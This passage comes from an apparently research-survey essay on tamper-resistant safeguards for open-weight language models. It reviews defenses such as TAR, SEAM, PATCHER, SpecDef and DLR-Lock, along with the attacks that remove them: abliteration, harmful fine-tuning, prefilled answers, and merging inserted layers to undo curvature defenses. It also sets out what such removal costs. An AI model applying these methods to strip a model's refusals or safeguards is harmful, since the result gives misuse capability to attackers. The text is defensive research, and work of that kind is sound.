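| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM failed because abliteration involves no harmful training and so never triggers the collapse that SEAM builds in. After one abliteration, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. TAR did better on this comparison, though its MMLU score was about 20 points below the original model's before any attack.

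For the figures in the table, the researchers made up to 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version answered it. A single version, chosen beforehand using other requests, succeeded against SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten versions, the rate was at least 70% on all three. An attacker can keep several copies and try each request on all of them with little effort.

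TAR's results are harder to interpret. On HarmBench, the paper reports its success rate under abliteration as 33% in one comparison and 77% in another. On BeaverTails, the rate is 26% in the main test but 83% in a later experiment with a different training setup. The researchers also trained their own TAR models, using rehearsed attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 64. TAR may offer some protection against abliteration, but it is unclear from these results how much.

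The same researchers propose a partial repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART simulates abliteration during defensive training by editing the model, then makes the edited version less likely to produce harmful answers. On a small Gemma model with ordinary refusal training, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

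On the larger Llama model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. The best combination in the study was ART added to TAR. Fine-tuning then succeeded on 43% of requests, while abliteration, which takes fewer resources, still succeeded on 67%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same kind of weakness in three other models: a Llama model with a self-destruction safeguard, Qwen3.5, and SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Harmful responses increased substantially when the researchers combined malicious instructions with prefilled answers, and when they suppressed the models' internal refusal signal. The researchers recommend that developers test safeguards against changes to prompts, internal activity and weights before releasing a model.

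These attacks are a problem even for a defense that could survive unlimited fine-tuning. The argument from control covered only choices about training, but an attacker can also edit the model directly without training it. A tamper-resistant refusal has to withstand those edits too, and most of the defenses discussed here were not designed to do so.

### Rehearsing longer attacks

Defenders can reply that the early defenses simply practiced against opponents who were too weak. Even TAR rehearses only 64 training steps at a time, while an attacker may run thousands. Longer rehearsals would be expensive if the defender needed a new one before every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces that cost with a method called PATCHER:

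1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 300 steps.
2. Record the total change in the weights, δ.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both as it is and with δ added to its weights.
4. Discard δ and begin again from the improved model, for 15 rounds in all.

If θ is the model's weights and L is its loss on safe answers, the third step minimizes

½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ).

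The saving comes from using the same δ 1,000 times. It gradually becomes out of date as the model changes, but a mathematical analysis in the paper suggests that this does little harm. Let T be the number of steps in the real attack, S the number in the rehearsal, and η the learning rate. For a small η, the relative error in the direction of the defender's update is at most about

η(aT + b(T − S)),

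where a and b are constants that depend on the shapes of the loss functions. Making S closer to T shrinks the second term. In a separate calculation with S equal to T, reusing δ for k updates adds an error proportional to η²Tk, which is small when η is small.

This supports longer rehearsals, but it does not guarantee lasting protection, because the term aT keeps growing with the length of the real attack, even if the rehearsal is just as long. The derivation also assumes that the defender rehearses with the attacker's data and learning rate, which a developer releasing weights cannot know.

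The PATCHER experiments are nevertheless the best recent evidence for defenses of this kind. In the main test, the researchers attacked a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights by training all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. They repeated the attack with five random seeds. With ordinary refusal training beforehand, the attacked model answered an average of 51.1% of harmful requests across three test sets. With PATCHER, it answered 20.9%, and it could still learn the mathematics. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training. Running PATCHER's rehearsal and defense at the same time on separate processors reduced its training time to 1.55 hours.

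PATCHER also kept its advantage as the attacker trained for longer on a fixed set of examples. This goes some way toward answering Zloczower and colleagues, whose attacks varied the length of training in the same way. But the protection weakened as the attacker used more distinct examples. It also weakened when the attack differed from the rehearsal in other ways, as these average success rates show:

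| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Twice the learning rate | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| A different optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| A preference-based objective, two settings | 46.8% and 40.7% | 44.6% and 42.1% |
| Adapters at five times the learning rate, two sizes | 67.5% and 73.9% | 61.0% and 63.3% |

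PATCHER helps in most rows, but by much less than in the main test. It makes almost no difference against the preference-based objective, which trains the model to favor harmful answers over its own refusals. Even a moderately higher learning rate more than tripled the attack success rate against PATCHER.

Even the main result depends heavily on which model grades the answers. The researchers used the language model Qwen3-Max to decide which answers were harmful, and by its grading, PATCHER reduced successful requests by 59% on average. When four other models graded the same test, PATCHER still reduced successful requests under each of them, but only by 22% to 27%, largely because they found far fewer harmful answers from the model with ordinary refusal training. When a student labeled a sample of responses by hand, Qwen3-Max's grades matched the labels reasonably well but not closely. So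 PATCHER probably helps, but the size of its benefit is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Larger models have so far been harder to protect. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the main attack still succeeded on 56.4% of AdvBench requests and 55.5% of HEx-PHI requests. With ordinary refusal training, it succeeded on about 91% of both. TAR also did badly throughout the study, but for the smaller models the researchers gave it 250 rounds of training instead of the 750 that Tamirisa and colleagues used, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better when TAR is fully trained.

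PATCHER improved resistance to some jailbreak prompts, which is encouraging because its training did not target them. The success rate of one automated prompt attack fell from 53.5% to 15.0%. But the study did not test abliteration, and training against the changes caused by fine-tuning may not cover the change abliteration makes.

The obvious next step is to rehearse with more learning rates, optimizers and objectives, as PATCHER's developers suggest. Lengthening the rehearsal alone seems less promising. Resistance improved quickly as they extended it from 50 to 300 steps, and then the gains tapered off, perhaps because a longer simulated attack drifts further from the real one.

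## Whether lasting resistance is possible in theory

Experiments on existing defenses can't rule out a better one, but theory might. Most of the theory so far concerns the speed of training. An attacker who fine-tunes a model moves from the released weights to harmful ones in small steps, and the shape of the loss around the released weights limits the size of those steps. If a developer could choose that shape and an attacker could not change it back, resistance might last.

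### Steep directions force small steps

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is

½(100x² + y²).

This is a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a gently sloping floor in the y direction. Each training step subtracts the slope times the learning rate. At any learning rate above 0.02, the model lands higher up the opposite wall with each step and the loss grows without limit. At 0.03, for example, each step turns x into −2x. At 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step, taking 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

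The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Here it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, in this case 100 and 1. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so here it is 100. With a condition number of 10,000, the same descent would take about 46,000 steps.

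Training slows when some directions are far steeper than others, or when the only stable learning rates are so small that the computer rounds the changes away. High curvature alone does not slow it. If both curvatures were 100, a learning rate of 0.01 would reach the bottom in one step.

### Immunization as a bad condition number

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define an immunized model in these terms. Their attacker leaves the model's feature extractor, the part that turns an input into a list of numbers, as it is and trains only a final linear layer on top. The model counts as immunized if it meets three conditions:

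1. On the harmful task, the condition number is much larger with the extractor than with the raw data.
2. On the ordinary task, it is no larger with the extractor than with the raw data.
3. The model still does the ordinary task about as well as before.

The analysis assumes that the extractor is a square matrix, θ, and that the loss is the squared error. The Hessian for either task is then θᵀKθ, where K measures how much that task's inputs vary in each direction. Suppose K has singular values of 4 and 1 for the harmful task and 100 and 1 for the ordinary one, along the same two features. An extractor that shrinks the first feature tenfold divides the curvature in that direction by 100. The ordinary task's condition number falls from 100 to 1, while the harmful task's curvatures become 0.04 and 1, so its condition number rises from 4 to 25.

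If both tasks have the same K, they have the same Hessian whatever the extractor does, and immunization is impossible. Zheng and colleagues suggest that immunization also fails when the two datasets merely vary along the same directions in the same order. That seems too strong, because the example above has this property and still allows immunization. But the general point matters for language models, because their harmful and ordinary tasks often involve similar text.

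In the linear case, an attacker can avoid the defense by training on the raw data, which the first condition uses as its baseline. With a deep network, the attacker would find it much harder to do without the extractor. Zheng and colleagues immunized two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), that other researchers had trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They used two tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones: identifying car models and guessing the country where a photo was taken.

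| Network and "harmful" task | Harmful condition number | ImageNet condition number | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, so an attacker who trains one layer by plain gradient descent would need about 2 to 21 times as many. Someone with the weights could also retrain the extractor, which this attacker doesn't try. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantees don't extend to deep networks.

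### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues, in their February 2026 study of training speed, considered an attacker who fine-tunes the whole model. A developer could try to trap the model in a bad local minimum, a dip from which every small step leads uphill, but such dips are rare in large networks, hard to find and easy to escape with some randomness. Moving the released weights far from harmful ones is also difficult, because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option they considered relies on curvature.

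The proven lower limit on the Hessian's largest singular value is the largest singular value of a weight matrix inside the model, multiplied by factors that depend on the neighboring layers and on how well their directions line up. A developer can therefore make the loss curve more sharply by enlarging a weight matrix's singular values. If the directions don't line up at all, the limit drops to zero, so changing several layers is safer than changing one.

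The SpecDef method multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of a few layers by a large number and inserts an extra layer that shrinks the result back, so the model's outputs stay the same. With single numbers in place of matrices, this is like replacing a weight of 1 with the product 10,000 × 0.0001. If the loss is ½(uv − 1)² and uv is 1, the largest curvature is u² + v². That is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and about 100 million for the new pair, so the largest stable learning rate is 50 million times smaller. At that rate, the rest of the model would hardly change. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth, which leaves the attacker with no rate that works.

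Developers can apply SpecDef quickly and with little effect on the model's performance. Changing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds, and benchmark scores moved by no more than a point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model whose biosecurity knowledge an earlier method had removed, then trained the model on biosecurity questions at five learning rates, three times each. With a multiplier of 10,000, all 15 runs diverged, meaning the model became at least twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. Without SpecDef, the model passed the 60% target within about 120 steps at every rate. Training on harmful answers was harder to block. Some of those runs did not diverge with a multiplier of 10,000, but all did with a multiplier of one million.

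A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps stay stable. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average run at the lowest learning rate from 580 steps to 16, and the average final score was above the target, although at least one run diverged. Mild rescaling made a filtered model learn faster in the October 2026 experiments for the same reason.

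Optimizers that correct for curvature might get around SpecDef, so Rosati and colleagues tested three of them. Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian did so at 10,000. Muon did best. At 1,000 and its highest learning rate, it reached the target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 without the defense, but it diverged in every run at 100,000. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate curvature one weight at a time, whereas SpecDef puts much of the curvature into interactions between weights. The curvature also changes quickly as the weights change, so a correction is soon out of date. On a toy problem small enough for exact calculation, Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, still needed a learning rate 10,000 times smaller after SpecDef.

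These attackers change only the optimizer. An attacker who inspects the file can do something much simpler and merge the layers, as Rosati and colleagues concede. Two linear layers with nothing between them are equivalent to one, and the factors of 10,000 and 0.0001 multiply to 1. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, that the known ways of rearranging weights without changing a model's outputs follow simple patterns, which an informed attacker can detect and reverse with almost no effort. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition.

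### What it costs to undo

A developer might disguise the change better. Rosati and colleagues therefore proved a limit that doesn't depend on the attacker finding the inserted layers. If a network has n layers and their largest singular value is M, the attacker can reduce that value to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, without changing the model's outputs.

Four consecutive layers that each stretch their input by a factor of 10 can replace one layer that stretches it by a factor of 10,000. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the largest singular value therefore falls to 10. Each original layer needs three extra layers, so a 32-layer network needs at most 3 × 32 = 96 extra layers.

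The developer can respond with a larger M, but this helps very little, because the number of layers the attacker has to add grows only with the logarithm of M. If M is 100 million, the attacker takes k = 8 and gets back to 10 with at most 224 extra layers. Making M 10,000 times as large has little more than doubled the number of added layers.

The extra layers increase the attacker's memory use and the time each training step takes. On a Llama model with one altered layer and a multiplier of 100,000, adding a single layer restored training, which reached the target in 130 steps, compared with 80 without the defense. A multiplier of a billion required three added layers. Rosati and colleagues also altered every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, using a multiplier of ten million. Undoing those changes raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to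 7.5 seconds, which is still within the capacity of an ordinary gaming computer. Because nothing separates the added linear layers, the attacker could in principle multiply them back together after training, so the model would not have to stay larger.

### What the theorem covers

To show that the attack works beyond SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues proved that a developer can raise the loss's curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. The proof assumes that inputs are bounded. It also assumes that the activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations between layers, do not magnify their inputs and have small first and second derivatives. Today's language models roughly fit these assumptions, though an unusual architecture might not. When the assumptions hold, the two theorems cover every defense that relies on raising curvature without limit.

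Rosati and colleagues go further and write that any method that maximizes harmful training time is open to this attack. Their theorems don't support so broad a claim. The researchers set aside bad local minima and distance based on earlier research, without proving that neither could work. The formulas that link curvature to speed give a number of steps that is always enough, so higher curvature weakens the guarantee of fast training but doesn't prove that training will be slow. Lowering the singular values doesn't guarantee that training will succeed either, so the experiments are needed to test whether it does.

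Several defenses work in other ways. According to the same study, earlier methods such as TAR and RepNoise barely change the weights' singular values. They seem to make the loss locally flat for harmful data, and Rosati and colleagues weakened them by making the loss steeper, the reverse of the attack on SpecDef. A self-destruction defense doesn't need to slow harmful training. Filtering keeps facts from the model, and rearranging its layers can't supply them, though part of a filtered model's resistance may come from how its weights are scaled.

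The theorem therefore rules out one family of defenses against an informed attacker, but the claim that no released model can have lasting protection is still unproven. Rosati and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods, special hardware and changes in architecture as ways to get security guarantees, though they develop none of these.

### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple give a worked example of the architectural route. They doubt that training can produce weights that resist further training, because the attacker has the same tools as the defender. They tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using 29 settings at each of three learning rates. Training never found weights that were much steeper but gave the same outputs, although simple rescaling can produce such weights.

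An alternative, DLR-Lock, exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A running model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but training has to store or recompute them to calculate the gradients. DLR-Lock replaces one large block in each layer with a chain of about 140 very thin ones that together imitate the original block with about the same number of weights. The model then takes somewhat longer to run, but training it takes far more memory, and the usual training settings no longer work well.

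One experiment compared locked and unlocked versions of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, both fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The unlocked model reached the locked model's best loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens. The locked model also has to recompute intermediate results, which takes a third more computation per token, so it needs at least 6.4 times as much computation to reach that loss. The locked model never matched the unlocked model's best loss. But locking lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%, and people who fine-tune the model for harmless purposes need the extra computation too.

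A factor of 6.4 is small when the original attack needs few resources. An attacker could also convert the thin chains back into ordinary blocks. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much computation as the locking itself, which for this model was 6.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on one modern processor running near full speed. Only one person has to do it and share the result, though a larger model would take more computation to unlock. DLR-Lock also offers no obvious protection against abliteration, which requires running the model but not training it.

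### Keys and special hardware

A developer can also publish the weights but keep other information secret. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, train only 70% of a model's weights, leave the rest at their random starting values, and don't reveal which are which. An outsider who fine-tunes all the weights disturbs the untrained ones too. After full fine-tuning, a model with about a billion weights scored 76.0% on a test of judging sentiment, compared with 83.1% for a normally trained one. The difference is modest, and Sakamoto and colleagues object that both models scored near chance on some tasks before fine-tuning, so the tests can't show that the method preserves ability. They also suspect that statistics such as the size of each weight could reveal which weights were trained.

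El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, use a key to hide a capability inside a published file. The key specifies how to swap about 5% of the weights between positions. The published model behaves normally, but making the swaps gives it an extra ability, such as using Spanish or recalling 400 invented biographies. When the researchers fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, it recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Random samples of up to 90% of the key also revealed almost nothing.

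The models had at most 650 million weights, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof. The altered weights also leave a statistical trace that partly reveals which weights the key moves, but not how it moves them. The biography test favors the method, because nobody can work out an invented person's salary from other people's. The public version learned the biographies it was given as quickly as a model with nothing hidden in it. So the key may stop people from extracting the hidden capability, but it doesn't stop them from teaching the model the same thing from other sources. This gives a developer roughly the same protection as filtering.

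Some locks stop the whole model from working properly without a secret key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that earlier versions weaken when someone fine-tunes the model after release. The paper's method allows fine-tuning with the key and reduces accuracy to near chance without it, but applying the method to large language models is still future work.

Encryption has a much firmer theoretical basis, but it protects a file only while the file stays encrypted. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format that encrypts each weight matrix separately and gets the keys from a server that checks whether the user has permission. Once an authorized computer decrypts the weights, the computer's owner can copy them unless the hardware prevents it. Hardware attestation would let a chip prove to the developer which software it is running before the chip receives a key. Functional encryption would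 let a user compute a permitted result from encrypted data without seeing the data itself.

Whether such a release is still open depends on what people can do with the file.

| Release | Run it on any machine | Inspect it | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR-Lock | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Hidden capability, without the key | Public abilities only | The weights, but not their secret arrangement | Public version only |
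| Encrypted file with a key server | With permission | After decryption | After decryption |
| Weights locked inside approved hardware | No | No | Only as the developer allows |

A model locked with DLR-Lock is still an open-weight model, although changing it is expensive. The model with a hidden capability combines an open release of a weaker model and a closed release of a stronger one in the same file. The encrypted file is a closed model that runs on the customer's premises, and *CryptoTensors* presents its format as a way to distribute closed-weight models. That might suit a hospital, which could keep patient records on its own machines, but an outside researcher could not study or adapt the model without permission.

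The argument from control doesn't apply when hardware keeps the weights out of the user's reach, because the user no longer controls them. A secret key is less reliable protection. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. If it leaked, people could unlock the hidden capability in every copy already downloaded.

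## What a delay is worth to a developer releasing weights

A safeguard that only raises an attacker's costs is worth more the longer attackers cannot afford to remove it. Biology is the usual test case, because developers fear that a model could give novices the knowledge of trained virologists. According to a July 2026 analysis of biological risk, undoing the best published safeguard, the filtered training data of *Deep Ignorance*, costs roughly $200 on a model with about 7 billion weights.

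O'Brien and colleagues report that their attack of about 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found that two providers listed the similar H100 at $3.99 an hour and Amazon listed it at $5.97. At those prices, the attack would cost between $136 and $203.

Other estimates are lower. Casper and colleagues write that even attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The February 2026 attack on the same filtered model took about 126 steps, which would cost $2.50 at the same price per step. However, that attack trained on the benchmark's own questions. None of these figures includes failed attempts, the attacker's time or the work of collecting data.

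### The cost of starting from scratch

A safeguard can't cost an attacker more than training a new model would. The filtered model took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, which would cost between $62,000 and $93,000 at the same rental prices. Attacking it takes 34 processor-hours, about 0.2% of the training time. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, the limit is roughly $8 million to $13 million.

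The real ceiling may be much lower. Most of what a model learns in pretraining has nothing to do with virology, and an attacker who wants help with one subject could leave a lot of it out.

### Three years above $10,000

Suppose a developer wants to keep out anyone with less than $10,000 for three years, while other people prepare defenses. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r each year, then breaking the safeguard today must cost at least

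$10,000 × r³.

The July 2026 analysis used two values of r. Better chips alone make computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year, and a 3-fold yearly gain from better training methods raises the combined rate to 4.2. Over three years, these rates compound to 1.4³ = 2.74 and 4.2³ = 74.1. The safeguard must therefore cost about $27,000 to break today at the slower rate (137 times the $200 attack) and about $740,000 at the faster one (about 3,700 times).

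No safeguard on a model with 7 billion weights can meet the higher target of $740,000, because training the model again would cost far less. Even a perfect safeguard, which would cost $80,000 to remove, would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for only about six years at the slower rate and less than a year and a half at the faster one. A safeguard on a model as expensive as gpt-oss-120b could meet either target in principle, but no existing safeguard comes close.

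### How fast costs are really falling

The 1.4 figure is fairly accurate. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's underlying analysis gives a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66, which moves the $27,000 target to between $25,000 and $46,000. Performance per dollar grew by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over.

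But those are purchase prices, and a small attacker rents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the rental price of H100s had risen by 40%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median hourly price rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026 for processors launched between 2020 and 2023, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest ones. These medians don't track the cost of a fixed amount of computing, because the newest chips do more work per hour and the set of listings changes from month to month, but they are still a good reason not to treat 1.4 as a guaranteed minimum. If rents stayed flat for three years, a safeguard that cost $10,000 to break today would be enough.

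Software progress is far less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives a rate of about 3-fold a year from the falling price of running open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece whose author admits the estimate might change from day to day, settles on 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* goes higher still. Combining the opinion piece's range with Epoch AI's current figure for chips gives very different targets:

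| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Cost to break today for three years above $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Chips only, July 2026 figure | $27,000 |
| 1.49-fold | Chips only, current figure | $33,000 |
| 2.98-fold | Current chips, software at 2-fold | $265,000 |
| 4.2-fold | July 2026 figures for both | $740,000 |
| 14.9-fold | Current chips, software at 10-fold | $33 million |
| 74.5-fold | Current chips, software at 50-fold | $4.1 billion |

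The last two rows exceed the cost of training gpt-oss-120b, so at those rates no safeguard on that model could last three years.

I don't think

 the software rates belong in the price of removing a safeguard, though. They measure how much less computing it takes to train a new model to a given level, so they lower the ceiling. Someone fine-tuning a file released two years ago gains nothing from a better architecture or cleaner pretraining data. The cost of removal falls with the price of computing and with better attacks, and better attacks can arrive suddenly, as the 126-step attack did.

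A safeguard therefore stops an attacker only while removing it and replacing the model are both too expensive. If replacing a model costs $10 million today and the price falls 4.2-fold a year, it drops below $100,000 after about three years and below $10,000 after about five. If the price falls only because chips get cheaper, it takes almost fourteen years to reach $100,000.

Small attackers may also benefit less from software progress than large companies do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, cites an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is about 2.5-fold a year. At small scales, the paper could account for a gain of less than 100-fold over the same period, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

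### Larger models and more capable helpers

The $200 figure comes from a small model, and nobody knows how it grows with size. One simple assumption is

C = $200 × (N / 7 billion)ᵏ,

where C is the cost of removing the safeguard, N is the number of weights and k sets how quickly the cost grows. If a larger model needs the same number of training steps, and each step costs more in proportion to its size, k is 1. A model with 70 billion weights would then cost $2,000 to attack. Reaching the $27,000 target at that size requires a k of about 2.1, and reaching $740,000 requires about 3.6. At 700 billion weights the required values fall to about 1.1 and 1.8. In every case the number of steps has to grow along with the model.

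There are reasons to expect a shorter delay for larger models. They learn more from each example and may be better at working out filtered facts from related ones. Many recent models also use only some of their weights at a time. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists a smaller version of Inkling, an open-weight model from July 2026, with 276 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active. A training step on this version needs roughly as much arithmetic as one on a 12-billion-weight model, though the attacker still needs enough memory for all 276 billion.

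There is little evidence about how resistance changes with model size. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tested models with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was harder to undo in larger protein models, but their models had at most 3 billion weights. If resistance grows quickly with size, developers should concentrate on large models, since small ones will soon be cheap to replace.

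Price also doesn't measure the skill an attacker needs. Fine-tuning a large model used to take an engineer who could write the training code, choose the settings and work out why a run had failed. AI agents increasingly do this work. In a demonstration reposted by TraeAI, Inkling runs as an agent and fine-tunes itself to avoid a letter of the alphabet, a behavior the user described. The task is harmless, but it required little from the user. As agents improve, removing a safeguard mainly requires paying for computing and finding the data.

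### What a modest barrier can still do

A modest barrier works against casual misuse only as long as copies of the model without it are hard to find. Defenders of such barriers can argue that most people who would misuse a model are not determined. Someone who types a dangerous question out of anger or curiosity probably won't rent a processor to remove the barrier, but that person can download a copy from somebody who already has.

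A $10,000 barrier may stop few people from making biological weapons. Producing and spreading a pathogen also requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Anyone who can pay for those can pay another $10,000, and anyone else would probably fail even with a helpful model.

A delay can also give other people time to prepare, for example by patching software or improving defenses against disease. How much this helps depends on whether they use the time and on what other developers do. If another company releases an equally capable model without a safeguard after six months, a safeguard built to last three years provides only six months of delay. A safeguard that will take two years to develop has to withstand the cheaper attacks available by then, and it helps little unless most developers of capable open models adopt it.

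The argument about responsibility depends less on how much it costs to remove a safeguard. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands and several countries, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for harm. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken ordinary refusals by accident. If a safeguard survives ordinary use and fails only under training aimed at removing it, whoever removed it can hardly claim they did it by accident, even if the training cost them just $200. Someone still has to trace the altered model to that person, and common changes such as fine-tuning or merging two models can make current watermarks undetectable.

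### Testing the model an attacker would make

A developer can also plan as if the delay were worth nothing. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be harmful and measured how dangerous it became. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure sum on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is thousands of times the $200 needed to attack the filtered model.

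OpenAI easily removed the model's refusals with further training that rewarded compliance, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving general ability. It then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on 264 challenges.

OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" capability. In biology, a model rated High gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still well below human experts at finding mistakes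 in laboratory protocols.

The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and its failures came mostly from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

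This is better evidence about an open release than a refusal rate is, because it concerns the model that attackers will have. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and they didn't put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, so a better-prepared attacker might get further. However, they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. Their results also reflect the attacks available at the time, and the weights stay public while attack methods and tools improve.

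Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases can reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability, and they name tamper-resistant training among the approaches developers would then need. Worst-case testing can show that a model is too weak to need a lasting safeguard, but it doesn't provide a safeguard for a model that needs one.

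### Opening access in stages

A developer can also create the delay before release, while it still controls the weights. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati was at OpenAI at the time. Her company has since proposed a more gradual form of delay.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests that a developer move through stages such as monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each stage the developer picks the most open option that the evidence supports. Defenders can then work with a capable model before attackers can download it, and a model that is too risky to release today may become acceptable once defenders have used that time. The developer has to move through the stages quickly, because defenses built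 around an old model soon lose relevance.

A staged release has a clear advantage over immunization as a way to gain time. A company that needs another three months can keep the weights for that long, but it can't extend the life of a safeguard in a file that people have already downloaded. However, legitimate users have to wait longer for a model they can run and change themselves. A staged release also doesn't delay access to an equally capable model that a competitor publishes immediately.

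Thinking Machines tested Inkling internally and with four outside organizations before releasing its weights. It also ran a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Like OpenAI, it relied mainly on a comparison with what was already available, but it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customization would make harmful abilities easier to use.

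Few developers report anything similar. In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading organizations on Hugging Face. Six families' documentation mentioned curating training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of deliberate tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may do more than they document, and the sample dates from October 2025, before Inkling. Casper and colleagues also see little commercial incentive to build stronger safeguards, because the work is expensive and enough tampering can defeat any safeguard.

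## Settings in which the provider keeps control of training

A company that hosts fine-tuning and keeps the weights can step in before, during and after every training run, so it doesn't need a safeguard that outlasts an attacker's budget. The argument from control therefore applies only partly to such a company, and how far it applies depends on what the customer or attacker gets to decide.

| Setting | Training data | Objective | Training run | Original weights | Outputs | Fit of the vaccine analogy |
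|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Good, but nobody outside can fine-tune |
| Poisoned training data | Provider, except what the attacker plants | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Partial: the harm arrives while the defense is still forming |
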